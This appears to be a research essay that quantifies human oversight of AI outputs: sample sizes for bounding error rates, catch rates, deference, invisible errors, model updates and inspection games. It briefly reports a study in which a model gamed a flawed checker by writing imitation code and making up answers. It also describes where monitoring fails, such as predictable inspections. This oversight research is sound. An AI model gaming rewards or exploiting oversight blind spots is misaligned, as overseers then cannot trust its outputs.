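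In the model, an AI gets a share p of its outputs wrong. People check a share v of the outputs and catch a share s of the errors in those they check. Suppose at first that all errors are equally easy to catch, that checkers never reject good work and that the AI doesn't change. For s, the examples use two rates measured by Shi and colleagues: 36.7% for raters working without AI and 20.6% for raters working with an AI's candidate answers. Both rates are for committees of three, so one check here means three people's judgements.

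### Measuring the error rate

Vets have a similar problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. Absolute proof would take a perfect test on every animal. Vets instead choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and test enough animals that they would very probably find a case if the infection were at least that common (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*).

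For an AI, each random check finds an error with probability ps, so n checks find nothing with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean checks that rules out an error rate above p with 95% confidence:

n ≈ 3/(ps).

If checkers catch everything, this becomes the "rule of 3" in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety. When none of n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n.

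To rule out an error rate above 0.1%, a company would need 3,000 checks if checkers caught every error, about 8,200 if they caught 36.7% of errors, and about 14,500 if they caught 20.6%. These numbers don't depend on the total number of outputs, so the share that people must check falls as use grows. Catching a fixed share of the errors, however, takes more checks as use grows, as the last column shows.

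| Outputs | Checks to rule out an error rate above 0.1% | As a share of outputs | Checks to catch 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8,200 | 8.2% | 82,000 |
| 1 million | 8,200 | 0.82% | 820,000 |
| 10 million | 8,200 | 0.08% | 8.2 million |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed when the sample is a large share of the outputs. With only 10,000 outputs, about 7,100 checks are enough at the higher catch rate. At the lower rate, even checking every output once is not enough, because an error rate of 0.1% would mean ten errors and the checkers would still have a 10% chance of missing all ten.

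Election audits use the same principle. Stark (2023) estimates that auditors could confirm a statewide contest in California by checking about 70 randomly chosen ballots, if the reported results are accurate and the auditors accept a 5% risk of missing a wrong outcome. If they checked whole batches instead, they would need about 26,700 ballots.

Sampling AI outputs in batches also requires more checks if errors cluster. Suppose a company picks projects at random and checks 20 changes from each. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the standard adjustment, which multiplies the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items from each group and ρ is how alike items in the same group are. Even with ρ at 0.05, the company would need about 16,000 checks instead of 8,200.

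The sample also has to be random. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions, of which 80.5% were right. With 200 randomly chosen answers, spread in proportion across the model's levels of confidence, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. If someone had instead picked 200 answers by hand and found 80% of them right, the model's accuracy on all 8,000 could be anywhere from 2% to 99.5%, because nothing would be known about the other 7,800.

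Small samples can look more reassuring than they are. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model re-examined 40 judgements and agreed with all of them. According to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, the exact upper limit on the error rate after n clean checks is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so 40 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 7%. The code review study makes the same point and adds that a second model's agreement isn't verification. If the second model caught only 40% of the first one's errors, the limit would be about 18%.

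### When the sample isn't clean

A company whose agent comfortably meets the target will still usually find an error. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the target, the chance of finding none in 8,200 checks is only 22%. The company can plan a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

| Errors found | Checks needed to rule out an error rate above 0.1% (s = 36.7%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 12,900 |
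| 2 | 17,200 |

It has to choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding to the sample until the result looks good, it will pass some agents that should fail.

Mistaken objections are a bigger problem. If checkers wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, 8,200 checks produce about 410 mistaken objections, and an error rate of 0.1% adds only three correct ones. *Verifying Elimination Programs*, a paper on confirming that a disease has gone from an area, gives a formula for judging the total number of objections without sorting the correct from the mistaken. By that formula, the company would need about 1.3 million checks to have even a 50% chance of ruling out an error rate above 0.1%, even if the agent made no errors. Vets avoid this problem by investigating every positive test until they know whether the animal is infected. For the company, investigating 410 objections would take far less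 work than doing another million checks.

Calibrating an AI judge can take more human labels than the judge saves. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs in which one model judged another's answers. Even if the AI judgements were free and unlimited, only six pairs would need fewer human labels than a direct human audit of the same precision. On questions with images, no pair would. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. It accepted too many wrong answers, which hardly affected its accuracy because most of the answers were right.

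### Catching individual errors

An accurate estimate of the error rate doesn't help a customer whose invoice is wrong. The share of errors caught equals the share of outputs checked times the catch rate, so the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the number of outputs to keep catching the same share. At a catch rate of 36.7%, checking half the outputs catches about 18% of the errors, and checking all of them still misses almost two thirds.

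If a second person also checks everything and the two checkers' misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.633², or about 60%. Catching 90% would take five such checkers. Assuming unrelated misses is generous. If the two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.4, they would catch only about 51%. That correlation is a guess, though Shi and colleagues' figure of 0.41 for people and a model suggests it is plausible.

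A quick look at many outputs can catch more than a full check of a few. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by planting defects in drafts and having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them, looking up one line of a company's statement at a time. With one lookup per draft, the model caught about a third of the defects, and with nine it caught them all. If a reviewer had only nine lookups for nine drafts, fully checking one draft would catch a ninth of the defects on average, while making one lookup for each draft would catch nearly three times as many. This is evidence about one model and one kind of defect. People reviewing code might have to understand most of a change before they could spot anything.

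Choosing which outputs to check also helps. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor check every output whose confidence score is below a threshold, and a random few of those above it. The threshold rises when the auditor finds an error above it, so more outputs get checked, and falls slightly when the auditor finds an error below it. Over time, the share of errors that nobody audits settles at a level the company has chosen, such as 10%. This works even if the confidence scores are poor, although the auditor then has to check more outputs.

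The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If auditors randomly check 5% of the high-scoring outputs and the threshold moves at a typical rate (a step size of 0.1), the share of unaudited errors is guaranteed to be within 3 percentage points of the target after 1,000 errors, but only within 30 points after 100. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that auditors correct every error in the outputs they audit. If auditors caught only 36.7% of those errors, a company that left 10% of errors unaudited would catch 33% of all errors.

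### Supplying training feedback

A developer that trains on human approvals needs people to approve good outputs more often than bad ones. If the deferring share is d, a wrong output gets approval with probability

1 − (1 − d)s.

Suppose also that checkers wrongly reject 5% of good outputs.

| Deferring share | Wrong outputs approved (s = 20.6%) | Wrong outputs approved (s = 36.7%) | Good outputs approved | Gap between good and wrong (s = 36.7%) |
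|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 63% | 95% | 32 points |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 97.5% | 16 points |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 99.5% | 3 points |

The developer can learn from the gap in the last column. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of training in which an automatic checker rewards correct answers. In the basic theory, the learning signal is proportional to this gap. If the gap is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model learns the wrong thing, as *Rate or Fate* (2026) also shows. Deference alone can bring the gap close to zero but can't make it negative.

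Models can learn from feedback that is often wrong if the mistakes are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing 20% of the results lowered performance by about 1 percentage point or less, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Tolerance varies between models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model lost only about 4 points on a mathematics test when 40% of the rewards were wrong, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

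Mistakes that follow a pattern can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and still mostly did the sums, but its accuracy stalled at about 64%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code and make up an answer, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with about 86% under an accurate checker. This collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at first, because training makes the rewarded pattern more common.

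So the reason people defer matters. If they approve half the outputs without reading them because they are busy, the developer mainly needs more approvals. If they approve whatever comes with a confident summary, the model can learn to write confident summaries, the loop that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warned about. The evidence comes from automatic checkers and fairly small models, so applying it to human approvals is an inference.

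If reviewers deferred to the AI 90% of the time, a developer would need about 14 times as many approvals to tell good outputs from bad ones as well as it could with no deference. If it logged which approvals followed a check and discarded the rest, it would need no extra checks.

### Errors that no checker can see

A catch rate of 36.7% could mean that each checker has a 36.7% chance of spotting any given error, in which case a second check raises the share caught to 60%. It could also mean that every checker spots the same 36.7% of errors and misses the rest, in which case more checks add nothing.

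If s is zero for some kind of error, 3/(ps) is infinite. Suppose an agent makes visible errors in 0.05% of its outputs and invisible ones in 1%. The company could check every output and correctly conclude that visible errors are rare, but it would learn nothing about the invisible errors, which are 20 times as common.

Repeated audits have the same limit. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control they inspect. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one year and 68.6% over three. But if the auditor doesn't know that something counts as a fault, the chance of finding it stays at zero.

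Better AI detection doesn't solve this either. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food assistance programme. The AI couldn't detect some kinds of error, so it missed them even when it flagged every error it could detect. Ordinary reviews of unflagged cases could still find some of them. When the AI flagged only 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only AI-flagged cases, and 25 reached it when they also kept ordinary reviews. A company needs some evidence of a different kind from what its usual checks provide, such as complaints, server failures or a later audit of customers' accounts.

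### Rare, severe errors

Random checks are a poor way to look for disasters. Suppose one output in a million would cause serious harm. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 8.2 million checks that found no such output, and the company would probably hear about the harm before finishing them.

Meletis and colleagues describe how vets concentrate tests on the animals most likely to have an infection. A company could similarly concentrate its checks on changes that affect payments or delete records. If 1% of outputs contained 90% of the severe errors, checking all of that 1% would catch about 33% of severe errors, nearly as many as checking everything. The other 10% would be in outputs not marked as risky, so the company should still check a few of those at random. The 90% figure would also be a guess until somebody tested it.

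Checkers may do better when they know what danger to look for. In one set of detailed robot tasks, Shi and colleagues' unaided committees were right about 89.7% of the unsafe plans. With AI assistance, this fell to 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method. If a company's reviewers recognised dangerous changes as reliably as the unaided committees did, checking the risky 1% would catch about 81% of the severe errors.

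### Models that change

A clean sample from one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version. A company that updates its agent every month and wants the same assurance each time needs 8,200 checks a month, or about 98,000 a year. The required number of checks therefore grows with the number of updates, but not with the number of outputs.

The company may be able to use the evidence from its earlier checks. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists methods that combine earlier evidence with the chance that a disease has since arrived. Suppose the company was 95% sure that the old version's error rate was below 0.1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the update has pushed it above that. About 3,200 checks that find no errors would make it 95% sure again. The saving depends on the 10% estimate, which is hard to justify for a model that the developer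 has substantially retrained.

The catch rate can change too. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A drop that large would raise the number of checks needed to rule out an error rate above 0.1% from about 4,400 to about 17,600. A company that still assumed the old catch rate would do only a quarter of the checks it needed.

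### Firms that respond to inspection

In the cases so far, nobody has tried to avoid being caught. But suppose the law requires a firm to check its AI's work, and the firm can save money by having staff approve everything without reading it. A regulator then has to inspect often enough to make this unprofitable.

Economists study this as an inspection game. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, set out the basic version. Let G be what the firm gains by cheating, F the fine if the regulator catches it, and s the chance that an inspection reveals the cheating. If the regulator inspects with probability q, the firm keeps G with probability 1 − qs and pays F with probability qs. It breaks even when

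q = G/(s(G + F)).

Suppose cheating saves a firm $1 million a year and the fine is $4 million. If an inspection has an 80% chance of revealing the cheating, the regulator must inspect the firm in more than 25% of years to deter it. The regulator must inspect in more than 54% of years if that chance is 36.7%, and in more than 97% if it is 20.6%. If the chance is below 20%, even an inspection every year would not deter the firm.

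The regulator has incentives as well. If every firm complies, inspections look like a waste of money, but if the regulator stops inspecting, firms start to cheat. In equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the regulator keeps the fines. If an inspection costs $100,000, the regulator inspects in 25% of years and the firm cheats in 2.5%.

Bigger fines can lead authorities to inspect less without reducing cheating, according to earlier work by Tsebelis that Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) find the same effect in a model of AI training where one AI solves problems and another decides whether to audit the answers. Heavier penalties for the solver reduce the auditor's incentive to check. They therefore keep adjusting both AIs' rewards during training, which cut made-up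 answers by up to 52% in tests on programming problems.

A regulator can do better by committing to a random inspection schedule and keeping to it even when everyone seems to comply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that the inspected party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. But a firm that can count the regulator's visits will know when none are left for the year, and may then stop complying.

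### When nobody knows how many approvals are unchecked

The measurement calculations assume that the company knows how many outputs people actually checked. If it has only a log of approvals, it has to replace s with (1 − d)s, the share of errors that reviewers catch in their ordinary work, counting errors in outputs they don't read.

A company can directly measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the outputs they check. Suppose it plants 200 and the reviewers catch 40, or 20%. To rule out an error rate above 0.1%, they would have to review about 15,000 outputs without finding a real error. But 200 planted errors give only a rough estimate, and the true share could be from about 15% to 26%. A cautious company would assume 15% and require 20,000 outputs instead.

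The company could separate deference from poor checking by planting more errors in sessions where reviewers have to explain each change in writing. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors in those sessions and 20% in ordinary work, about half of their ordinary approvals are unchecked. This estimate would overstate deference if reviewers read more carefully when they have to write an explanation.

### Why there is no minimum percentage

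A company with a million outputs could measure a 0.1% error rate by checking 0.82% of them, but it would have to check 82% to catch three in ten errors. If a rule required every company to check 5%, this company would check more than enough to measure its error rate, but the rule would be nearly useless for catching errors. For a company with 10,000 outputs, 5% would be too little for either purpose.

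A company or regulator has to choose some of the inputs, such as the error rate it can tolerate and how confident it wants to be. The catch rates were measured, but in online raters. Experts might catch a larger share of errors, and people looking for much rarer errors might catch a smaller share. The rest of the inputs are guesses for almost any real workplace, including the share of people who defer, the share of errors that nobody can see, how much checkers' misses overlap, and the chance that an update makes the AI worse.

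The table also doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the checks, since checking can stop rewarding the checker long before it stops benefiting society. And it gives no minimum level of checking for preserving shared knowledge, because the point at which that knowledge collapses in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured.

| Purpose | What people must keep up | What makes it fail |
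|---|---|---|
| Measuring the error rate | About 3/(ps) random checks for each version of the model | The sample isn't random, or the company overestimates the catch rate |
| Catching individual errors | The share vs, so checks must grow with the number of outputs | Output grows faster than review, or checkers miss the same errors |
| Catching rare, severe errors | Checks on the riskiest outputs, plus some random checks on the rest | The errors occur where nobody expected them |
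| Supplying training feedback | A clear gap between approval of good and wrong outputs | Most approvals are unchecked, or people defer to features that the model can learn to produce |
| Deterring firms from skipping checks | An inspection probability above G/(s(G + F)) | Inspections rarely reveal cheating, or firms can predict them |
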